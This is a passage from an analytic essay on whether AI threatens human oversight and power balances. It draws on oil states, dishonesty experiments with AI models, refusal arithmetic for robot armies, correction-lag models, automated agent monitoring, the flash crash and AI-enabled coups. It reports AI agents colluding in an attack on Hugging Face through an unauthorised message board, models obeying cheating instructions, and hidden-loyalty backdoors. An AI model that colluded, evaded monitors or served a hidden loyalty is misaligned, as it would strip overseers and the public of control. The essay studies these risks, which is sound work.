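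The critic could also have said that powerful people have often had no use for some people's work. In much of North America, settlers came to want Indigenous peoples' land far more than their labour, and governments drove them off it. Kulveit and colleagues mention Indigenous peoples to make a different point. Indigenous artists today have better tools and larger audiences than before, yet their cultures have little influence in the states that surround them. Human culture might end up in a similar position beside a culture of machines.

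How those peoples lost their land is more relevant to the argument than the art is, because it shows that being unnecessary to those in power has long been very dangerous. This counts against any claim that the limit protected everybody until now. But the governments that took the land still depended on settlers to farm it, pay taxes and serve in the army, and no government has been able to treat its whole population as unnecessary.

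### What oil money does to governments

No state has ever run without people, so nobody can test the argument directly. But some governments need few taxpayers because they get their money from oil. Political scientists call a country that gets much of its revenue from abroad a rentier state. If the argument is right, the governments of these countries should be less answerable to their people.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Ross measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by the size of the economy, and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10, and accounted for each country's income, the Muslim share of its population, its membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic it had been five years earlier. An increase in oil wealth of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries differ, was associated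 with a drop of 0.49 points on the democracy scale over five years. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports didn't. Ross thinks this is because farming employs many people and the income usually goes to them rather than to the state.

Ross also looked at why oil might have this effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales became more democratic. When Ross added taxes to the calculation, the apparent effect of oil shrank by 17%, so the lack of taxpayers may explain some of the effect, but apparently not most of it. Oil states also spent more on their armed forces, although there was no sign that they had more soldiers.

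Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a serious problem for the study. Countries differ in many ways that are hard to measure, and some of these might make a country both reliant on oil and undemocratic. Comparing each country with itself reduces the risk of mistaking such differences for an effect of oil.

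Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, collected data going back as far as 1800 so that they could follow countries before and after they found oil or minerals. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. In 45 of the 53 resource-reliant countries they examined individually, resource wealth seemed to have done democracy no harm or even to have helped it.

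Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships became democracies at almost exactly the same rate whether or not they had oil. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often as the others, and five times as often when only the larger producers were counted as oil states. Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had looked at oil states in isolation. Many of these states had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved much further in the same direction.

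The change probably happened because, before the 1970s, a few foreign companies known as the Seven Sisters kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money went to the rulers instead. Ross was defending an earlier claim, which is a reason for some caution. But the result now held up when each country was compared with itself over time, and it came from the critics' own data.

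If Andersen and Ross are right, oil helped rulers only when the money reached them. The same may be true of AI. A government that can tax data centres on its own territory might be able to ignore its citizens, but one whose citizens lose their jobs to AI systems in another country might go bankrupt.

The evidence from oil is less alarming than the argument it supports. A drop of half a point, or even 1.5 points, on a ten-point scale is far from a complete loss of control. The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross calculated that a country of 20 million people that began to export $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Large discoveries in Norway, Britain and the United States had no discernible effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it had oil, and perhaps a country that is democratic when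 AI arrives has a similar advantage.

These figures show no threshold either. In Ross's model, each extra barrel does less damage than the one before, the opposite of what the distinctness view requires. This may not mean much, because the shape of the curve comes partly from how the model treats income. More importantly, even the most extreme oil state has lost only one of its reasons to care what people think. It may not need their taxes, but it still needs soldiers, clerks and oil workers.

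Rulers with oil money have still needed workers and soldiers. The shah of Iran's government had spent much of its oil money on the armed forces, but in autumn 1978 the oil workers went on strike and exports collapsed. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the government fell. If machines had pumped the oil and guarded the palace, neither the strike nor the army's declaration could have happened in the same way. Oil states therefore support the claim that rulers listen less to people they need less, but they can't show what happens when rulers need hardly anyone.

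### Do people refuse more often than machines?

Depending on people limits a ruler's power only if those people sometimes refuse orders that a machine would carry out. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured this with dice. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

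In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for reporting dice rolls on their behalf, some meant for a person and some for an AI model. Another 975 people received the instructions and earned money for following them. Nearly all the people and AI models that received honest instructions obeyed them. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, the AI models usually obeyed, but many people gave up their bonus and reported the true rolls. The wording of the instructions didn't explain this difference, since the result was the same when people received the instructions written for AI models and AI models received those written for people.

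Köbis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with taxes. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Across the two experiments, people followed roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. Machines followed about 95% of them in the dice experiment and 60% in the tax experiment.

These results probably exaggerate how often people refuse in real life. The participants were strangers on the internet who had only pennies to lose, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may go to prison and a clerk may lose a job that supports a family. The history of the East India Company and the cigarette makers showed that organisations have rarely struggled to find people who would go along for a salary.

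The figures for machines are out of date. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the AI agents of late 2026. The effects of different instructions are more informative. A general reminder that dishonesty is unfair made GPT-4 refuse most of the time but had much less effect on the other three. All four mostly refused to misreport the dice when a blunt ban on doing so followed the user's instructions. Whether these models refused therefore depended heavily on a sentence that someone else could add or leave out, while a person's conscience is harder to change.

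Other experiments in the series concern the people who give the orders. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the dice rolls themselves. When they had to write explicit rules for a simple program, about 75% were honest. When they only had to turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% were. People seem to find it easier to ask for dishonesty if they don't have to spell it out.

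This could matter more to a ruler than to someone playing for 60 cents. A governor who wants to end a protest by force has to tell an officer to do it, and the officer may ask for the order in writing. With an AI system, the governor could ask only for quiet streets by Friday, without saying how. However, Köbis and colleagues note that instructions to machines may leave more evidence than instructions to people.

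### A hundred thousand soldiers and a hundred thousand copies

Machines could refuse orders as often as people do and still be a very different kind of check on power. If a ruler orders 100,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each soldier independently has a 90% chance of refusing, about 90,000 will refuse and about 10,000 will obey. With so many soldiers, the number who obey will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300.

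Now suppose the soldiers are replaced by 100,000 robots that all run the same AI model, and the model has a 90% chance of refusing. If whatever makes one copy refuse makes them all refuse, then nine times out of ten the ruler has no army, and one time in ten all 100,000 robots open fire. On average 10,000 still obey, but the actual number is always either zero or 100,000.

Which army is safer depends on how many obedient soldiers the ruler needs. The table shows the chance that enough soldiers will obey for a small plan that takes 5,000, such as seizing a few buildings in the capital, and for a large one that takes 50,000, such as occupying the whole country.

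| Chance that each one refuses | Soldiers who obey | Small plan (5,000): soldiers | Small plan: copies | Large plan (50,000): soldiers | Large plan: copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 90,000 | Almost certain | 90% | Almost certain | 90% |
| 90% | About 10,000 | Almost certain | 10% | Almost impossible | 10% |
| 99.9% | About 100 | Almost impossible | 0.1% | Almost impossible | 0.1% |

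The copies are more dangerous when the ruler could not have found enough willing people. They are safer when he could have, and in history he usually could. Even if nine in ten soldiers would refuse to take part in a coup, a ruler who needs only 5,000 can look for them among the remaining 10,000. Identical robots offer him no such choice. (The table leaves out what the refusers do next. Ninety thousand soldiers who disapprove of a coup may well fight the ones who join it.)

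An AI army could be a stronger check than a human one if its developers trained it to refuse illegal orders and the training worked. A robot has no salary to lose and no family for the secret police to threaten, and repeated orders won't wear it down. If refusal is reliable enough, replacing soldiers with machines could make some abuses harder than they have ever been.

But the model has to refuse very reliably, because a ruler can ask more than once. Suppose each attempt is independent and the model refuses 90% of the time. After ten attempts with slightly different wording, the chance that it obeys at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If it refuses 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 1% after ten attempts but 63% after a thousand. Soldiers who have refused an order remember it and may warn other people or turn on the man who gave it, whereas an operator can restart a model with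 no memory of having refused.

People worry about AI-enabled coups partly because whoever controls the training of AI systems could train them never to refuse orders, while nobody can change the consciences of 100,000 people in a few days.

Real armies would fall between the two extremes. Soldiers watch one another, and a mutiny can spread from one regiment to the next, as it did in India in 1857. Copies of a model don't always behave identically, because the software that runs them usually includes some randomness and each copy sees a different situation. One example, which Ball also mentions, is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack. The agents' choices weren't independent, since they had been exchanging messages on a board that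 nobody had authorised. An army that used several models from rival developers would be less likely to obey or refuse all at once, though models trained on similar data might still fail in similar ways.

### Who would still be able to walk out?

Even a heavily automated state would need some people to train the models, make the chips and keep the power stations running. At first these people might have more leverage than workers usually do. Iran's oil workers were a small part of the workforce, but their strike did more damage than most because the government couldn't replace them. If 500 engineers are the only people who can keep a country's data centres running, each of them matters far more than one soldier in an army of 100,000.

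People's leverage depends on how easily those in charge could manage without them, and doesn't simply shrink in proportion to their share of the work. The last few essential workers may be very hard to do without, so their leverage could stay high for a long time and then disappear quickly once machines can do the remaining jobs too.

A small group is also easier to control. A ruler who couldn't afford to make 100,000 soldiers rich can do it for 500 engineers, watch them closely and threaten any who hesitate. The engineers may also have less in common with the population than the soldiers of 1857, who came from the society that the East India Company ruled. If they strike only for their own interests, no one will be left to refuse orders on everyone else's behalf. Most people could therefore lose their bargaining power well before the machines can run without anyone.

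## How much do speed and scale change?

Even in a society that still needs willing workers, an AI system or its owner might become too strong to stop after the first sign of trouble but before anyone responds effectively. People's power to refuse would then be of little use, because they would find out too late that they should have used it. It is hard to judge whether this would make AI a new kind of danger, because organisations have been getting faster and larger for centuries.

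### What "faster" and "bigger" mean

Claims about the speed and scale of AI often mix up four changes: faster thinking, more copies, faster improvement and wider reach.

Faster thinking lets a single system finish a task sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in about 88 hours. Another AI model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. If all of them ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, or around 30 words, while people speak two or three words a second. Much of what the agents wrote probably led nowhere, but human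 mathematicians also reach dead ends and take longer over them.

A developer can expand its workforce by copying AI agents, without hiring or training anyone. Within a week, OpenAI put nearly 100 agents on a related problem for about 50 hours, then scaled up to 10,000 for Navier–Stokes. The 10,000 agents worked a combined total of up to 880,000 hours, as many as one person would work in 440 years. No company could hire 10,000 good mathematicians that quickly at any price, though OpenAI could run that many agents only because it already had the computers. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at a time in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* But agents still coordinate badly, so their output grows more slowly than their number.

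Faster improvement means each new system arrives sooner or is a bigger advance on the last. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

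The evaluation group METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

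Reach is the number of people and places a system affects. In a January economic report, Anthropic (2026) estimated that at the current pace, people in every US state would use Claude equally often within two to five years. Earlier technologies of similar importance took about half a century to spread that evenly. The estimate rests on three months of data and could be badly wrong. Anthropic found no sign that countries with low use were catching up. Wide reach matters partly because people who depend on a system are reluctant to switch it off.

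Large organisations already have many workers and wide reach, and they can buy faster machines. But as Yudkowsky pointed out, they can't redesign their employees' brains, so self-improvement is the change with the least precedent.

### A race between growth and correction

A simple model shows how growth could defeat a remedy that used to work. Suppose an actor's power doubles every *d* months, and the correction lag is *L* months. Before anybody stops the actor, its power grows by a factor of

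2^(*L*/*d*)

If power doubles every 10 years and correction takes 20, power quadruples before the correction is complete. The East India Company's army grew at roughly this rate, from about 20,000 soldiers in the late 1760s to 260,000 in 1803. Parliament put the Company under supervision 19 years after it started collecting taxes. By then the Company had become much stronger, but it was still weaker than Parliament.

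If power doubles every 3 months and correction takes 2 years, power doubles eight times before it is corrected, growing by a factor of 256. Two years would be quick by historical standards, since even Volkswagen took about seven years to correct.

Suppose that correction becomes impossible once an actor's power has grown more than a hundredfold, perhaps because it can then defeat or outlast anyone who tries to stop it. The slow actor stays well below this limit, while the fast one passes it after about 20 months. The fast actor could differ from the slow one only in speed, with the same motives and methods. The same regulators could respond as competently as ever, but they would be four months too late. Under the failed-remedy test, the difference in speed would then count as a difference in kind.

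These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the power of AI systems in a unit that could double, and the limit of 100 is invented. Existing figures are poor substitutes. For example, Claude's share of leading research rose at least 26-fold in six months, which is nearly five doublings, but it can't double twice more without exceeding 100%.

The result is also very sensitive to the growth rate. With a two-year lag, a doubling time of 3 months gives a factor of 256, but one of 4 months gives only 64, which is within the limit. Doubling the pace of growth squares the factor, so an actor whose power would grow 16-fold in two years by doubling every 6 months would grow 256-fold at twice the pace.

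*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR as saying that the true acceleration could be closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier rate. If power grew at the same rate as abilities, which nobody has shown, the 16-fold growth in the example would become 37-fold at the low end of METR's range and 4,096-fold at the high end. Even a forecaster who accepted the whole model could therefore not say which side of the limit AI would fall on.

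Exponential growth doesn't last, either. If the East India Company had kept doubling its army every ten years until the Crown took over in 1858, it would have had almost 12 million soldiers. It fell far short because it ran out of places to conquer and money for conquest. AI could also run short of electricity, chips or useful data before growing 256-fold, and a defender of the continuity view can reasonably expect it to.

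Some past societies lost control faster than they could respond. The Aztec Empire fell about two years after Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico, and its rulers never regained power. This is good evidence that a threat can move too fast for a society to correct, but it also means that AI would not be the first such threat. Defenders of the distinctness view would have to add that AI could do this to every society at once, leaving nobody outside to help.

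### What if the overseers speed up too?

The model so far treats the overseers as standing still, which is unfair to them. Regulators, courts and rival companies can use AI as well. This could shorten the lag, and it could also make the overseers more powerful, so that they can stop a stronger opponent. If their own power doubles every *o* months, the actor's power relative to theirs grows by

2^(*L*/*d* − *L*/*o*)

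| Situation | Actor's power doubles every | Correction lag | Growth relative to the overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow actor, overseers stand still | 10 years | 20 years | 4 |
| Fast actor, overseers stand still | 3 months | 24 months | 256 |
| AI detects the problem immediately, but people still take 18 months to stop it | 3 months | 18 months | 64 |
| Overseers do everything four times as fast | 3 months | 6 months | 4 |
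| Overseers' power doubles every 6 months | 3 months | 24 months | 16 |
| Overseers' power doubles every 3 months | 3 months | 24 months | 1 (no relative growth) |

Overseers therefore don't have to match the actor's speed. If their power doubles half as often as the actor's, the factor falls from 256 to 16, well below the limit. Fast AI progress alone doesn't mean that oversight must fail.

Faster detection helps less if the response stays slow. *USA Today* reported the phone records collection in 2006, and the collection went on for nine more years. AI might have found the programme sooner, but it would not have made Congress or the courts act faster.

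MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use the term "asymmetric acceleration" for technology speeding up more than people and institutions can. If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But people can't learn, argue or negotiate ten times as fast, and many institutions follow fixed timetables. For example, America's drug regulator had to announce its advisory meetings on Covid vaccines at least 15 days in advance. Speeding up technology tenfold is therefore like keeping it at its original pace but letting people stay awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

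MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times the speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a much riskier course. The American government already had plenty of power in 1962, and more of it would not have made up for having less time to think.

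Anthropic has sped up oversight of its AI agents by automating checks, but people still can't review the agents' work at that speed. An automated monitor checks every action the agents propose before they take it, usually within seconds. Mint reports that in August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000. Another system checks the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

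So machines do nearly all the monitoring, and people see one in 2,000 of the cases that the machines flag as suspicious. This may be sensible, since nobody could read 100,000 transcripts a week. But we can't tell from the figures how many harmful actions the monitors missed. The system also depends on the monitors not sharing the agents' faults. If the monitor and the agents ran on similar models, they might overlook the same problems, and running the monitor faster would not help.

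### Five seconds in Chicago

Computers have already traded too fast for the people overseeing them in the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices were falling over fears about Greek government debt. A large fund manager started a computer program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tracking the shares of 500 big American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program kept its sales at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

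The two US market regulators reconstructed what happened next in a joint report that September. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. These trades raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster even though few other buyers wanted the contracts. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

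The contracts lost about 5% of their value in under five minutes, and the panic spread to ordinary shares. As many firms switched off their trading programs, some shares had almost no buyers left. Shares in Accenture, a large and healthy consulting company, sold for one cent.

No official could have worked out what was happening in time. A rule in the Chicago exchange's software stopped the fall. At 2:45:28 it halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, because the next trades would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, buyers came back and the price started to recover. Most shares had recovered within about half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the strangest trades.

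The market for shares had no equally fast rule. Exchanges had introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, but these required a fall of at least 10%, and the main index had fallen by a little over 9%. In June 2010 regulators approved a rule that stopped trading in a big company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes. They later replaced it with one that blocks trades at prices too far from the recent average, and lowered the threshold for the market-wide halt to 7%. The market-wide halt took effect on four days in March 2020, when Covid-19 caused a real panic, and trading resumed each time.

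The pause lasted five seconds. The first new rule took five weeks, and the official explanation took almost five months. Police arrested a London trader, Navinder Sarao, almost five years after the crash. American prosecutors said his fake orders had contributed to it. The authorities could take their time over the explanation and the arrest because the pause had already stopped the damage.

This is some of the better evidence for the continuity view, because a harm that unfolded at machine speed did not require a new kind of institution. Ordinary regulators and exchanges dealt with it by deciding in advance when trading should stop and having a machine stop it.

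The market was an easy case, though. Every trade in the contracts passed through one exchange, so the exchange could stop them all. Price is a simple warning sign, and the exchanges could reverse the worst trades afterwards. The selling program also could not continue elsewhere and did not try to. A misaligned AI agent might notice a halt coming and copy itself to another computer. Even in markets, halts do not always help. On 24 August 2015, the new rules stopped trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,200 times, and some of the pauses made it harder to work out what the funds were worth.

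OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar for AI development. Each developer would adopt common limits on its models and not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In the model's terms, this would hold back the actor's growth while the overseers catch up. One measure would be pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

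A halt needs a warning sign as reliable as a price, and pretraining loss may not be reliable enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of Anthropic but points out that pretraining loss does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit by putting its effort into that stage instead. An exchange can also halt every trader at once, while an AI developer that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors.

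### Does the rest of society set the pace?

The model assumes that AI's power grows at the same rate as its capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think this assumption is where such arguments go wrong. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society.

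AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but patients still won't get the drugs until clinical trials have shown that they are safe and effective, which takes years. Kapoor and colleagues think some of these obstacles should be removed, and they want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster. But they object to forecasts that ignore the obstacles on the assumption that a superintelligent system would remove them.

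Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. Electricity is a good example of the delay. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor and could stand wherever the work required.

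If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the model should use the doubling time of AI's power over society, which may be much longer than that of its abilities. Suppose abilities double every 3 months, but hospitals, companies and ministries change so slowly that AI's power over society doubles only every 3 years. During a two-year correction lag, that power would grow by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 256. Existing institutions would have time to respond without becoming any faster.

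Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that test results show how close AI is to automating its own development. Most of the tests use tasks with easily checked answers, and the researchers see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

Some of the evidence from inside Anthropic fits their view. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the company's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet METR estimates that progress has only about doubled. METR took the staff figure from interviews and informal polls, so the staff may have overestimated how much AI helped them. But both figures could be right if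 AI speeds up only part of the work.

A research project that takes 100 days would take about 50 if AI made 55 days of the work 12 times as fast. Those 55 days would shrink to less than 5, but the other 45, which might involve waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, would take as long as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 45 days, so speeding up the same tasks further could never make it much more than twice as fast as it was originally.

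People who expect AI to soon automate AI research reply that it will become able to handle the remaining 45 days too. Claude's share of leading research rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, which suggests that AI's abilities are expanding quickly. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

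AI research also avoids many of the obstacles that slow medical research. A developer doesn't need volunteers or a regulator's approval to test a new training method, and it runs the experiments on its own computers. METR looked for anything that would seriously hold up progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, but found nothing. METR added that its view had changed several times during the investigation, so it may have missed something.

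Neither the extrapolation nor the search for obstacles settles the question. The first quarter of a job is often easier to automate than the last. In November, ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quoted METR as saying that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". The rejected papers show what a few AI agents could do in 2026, but that may be a poor guide to 2027 if progress has doubled in speed.

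Even if AI research speeds up enormously, as optimists about automation expect, Kapoor and colleagues could still say that drug trials, elections and construction will go at their old pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse largely agree. They expect the fastest progress in fields like mathematics and computer science, and much less where experiments are slow or expensive. But they find the slowness of institutions alarming, while Kapoor and colleagues find it partly reassuring.

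Both reactions make sense, because slow institutions delay both the use of AI and the response to it. If AI can gain power only when ministries, armies and companies choose to adopt it, their caution limits how fast the danger grows, and slow correction may be good enough. But that caution delays only the correction if AI agents can gain power without anyone adopting them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for instance, did not need its permission. AI agents would need the least cooperation from society for actions such as hacking and copying themselves to new computers, and a great deal of it to run a country's hospitals or collect its taxes.

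Kapoor and colleagues want to make society better able to withstand harm from AI when attempts to align or restrict AI systems fail. They call this the most neglected defence. In the model, it would raise the limit beyond which correction becomes impossible. Raising that limit from 100 to 1,000 allows a little over three more doublings. This would gain 33 years against an organisation that doubles its power every ten years, and ten months against an AI system that doubles its power every three months.

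## What if people use AI to seize power?

There have always been people who wanted to rule everyone else, but they have needed accomplices. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could take the accomplices' place. If someone seized power with the help of obedient AI, their ambition would support the continuity view, and their lack of human accomplices would support the distinctness view.

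Hadshar notes elsewhere that mature democracies almost never have coups. One likely reason is that a general who wants to overthrow an elected government has to persuade many people to help, and any of them may report him.

### How a ruler could do without accomplices

The most open way to seize power with AI is to make AI systems loyal to one leader. A president might tell the army's suppliers that its robots must obey the president rather than the law, perhaps arguing that legal review is too slow in wartime. Rulers have demanded such loyalty from people. From August 1934, German soldiers swore obedience to Hitler personally instead of to the constitution. Most kept the oath, but ten years later a group of officers tried to kill him. Robots with the same loyalty might never rebel. But their training would be hard to hide, because the engineers, the generals and whoever approved the budget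 would all have to know about it. They could still object before the robots entered service, unless fear of a rival country's robots made them hurry.

A hidden loyalty avoids this problem. The AI system behaves normally until the person it secretly serves needs it. A few people at an AI company could build in the loyalty during training, and the company could then sell the system to ministries and armies that believed it served them.

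Governments have unknowingly bought compromised equipment before. For decades a Swiss company, Crypto AG, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged machines so they could read the customers' messages. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 on suspicion of spying, but the full story came out only in 2020.

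The cipher machines could only leak information, but an AI system could act, for instance by shutting down the defence ministry's computers on the day of a coup. Hadshar adds that such a system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps build. A conspirator might therefore need access to the training process for only a month.

The third route is exclusive access to the best AI. Besides hacking into a state's robots, a small group with far stronger AI than anyone else could use it to out-plan opponents, persuade officials to cooperate or design weapons in secret. This is more speculative than a coup by military robots, because the group would need an enormous lead in AI and not just a well-placed ally.

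A successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country, and no single government makes all the world's important decisions. Hadshar suggests that a country with a monopoly on advanced AI might gain more power by outgrowing everyone else. Suppose it starts with a quarter of the world's output, about the largest share any country has now, and doubles its economy every year while the others stand still. It would have 99% of the world's output in a little over eight years. But it would have to keep its monopoly that whole time, and other countries could notice what was happening long before then.

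### A 23% chance of rule by a few

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), written under a pseudonym, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Forethought published the estimate in its newsletter in November. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who gave the first assumption an 80% chance, and the second a 60% chance if the first holds, would get about 11% from cases where both hold (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.23). To get the total risk, they would have to add the chance of a power grab with AI that is only partly reliable.

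These are one author's judgements. The estimate combines gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, and its ranges are wide. There are no past cases to check it against. It is more useful for comparing the routes than for its total.

Small groups already rule large countries. China's Politburo, which has had about 25 members for years, leads a state of 1.4 billion people. But it has powerful rivals abroad, its members grow old, and it needs the cooperation of millions of officials and soldiers. Hadshar thinks AI could remove all three limits. A single world power would have no outside enemies, and AI systems could go on enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

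Most of the 23% involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. The first has the most familiar starting point of all the routes, because the autocrat already holds power at home, but no autocracy has ever controlled the whole world.

Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%. The main reason the figure isn't higher, according to nonplus, is that a company's own government could notice its growing power and step in. A government can pass laws, withdraw licences, arrest executives and send soldiers to a data centre, which is large, can't be moved and needs a lot of electricity.

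### Could a company defeat its own government?

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how a company might seize power anyway. The leading AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and their products are fairly interchangeable. But like Yudkowsky, Cotra thinks even a short lead could matter a lot if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company three months ahead would have AI about 19% more capable than its nearest rival's if abilities doubled every year, but eight times as capable if they doubled every month.

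Governments will increasingly need AI to defend against AI. They already need it to find weaknesses in software before attackers do, and may come to need it to catch fraud and stop drones. If one company's AI is far ahead, only that AI may be good enough. The police and the army would then depend on the company they were supposed to restrain. If that company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra says, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the whole government. The company could also refuse to sell its best AI to anyone and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

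Cotra and nonplus don't contradict each other, since a company could be able to overpower its government but unlikely to do so. Cotra gives no overall probability and says the danger depends on how fast AI improves. They disagree about whether the government would notice in time and whether its means of stopping the company would still work. For example, the robots a government sends to seize a data centre may run on software from that data centre.

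Even without advanced AI, dependence on one indispensable supplier has limited what militaries can do, though this falls short of seizing power. Gautam Mukunda recalls in *Trillionaires and republics will be a toxic mix* that in 2022 Elon Musk declined to extend his Starlink satellite internet service over Crimea, which stalled a planned Ukrainian strike on the Russian fleet. The US Space Force also relies on Musk's company SpaceX for launches that SpaceX's only competitor cannot carry out.

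There is also reason to doubt that governments will use the means they have. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes it as "morally binding". The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The government might therefore learn late that a company was preparing a coup, though this doesn't prove that it would do nothing to stop one. Parliament also learned late what the East India Company was doing, and many of the company's investors sat in the House of Commons.

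A government that does step in may make it easier for its own officials to seize power. One reader told Cotra that partial or full nationalisation is more likely, with the president's staff deciding whom the AI serves and who gets to use it. Hadshar similarly says that oversight can make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. In nonplus's terms, this would move some of the risk from the company routes to the larger group of routes that involve heads of government.

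Cotra proposes two rules that would restrain both. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody had better AI than everyone else for long. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. Outsiders would need to check that companies complied. The first rule would help a government see what AI a company has, and the second would help ensure that a government's AI was not under the supplier's control.

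### A second Gilded Age

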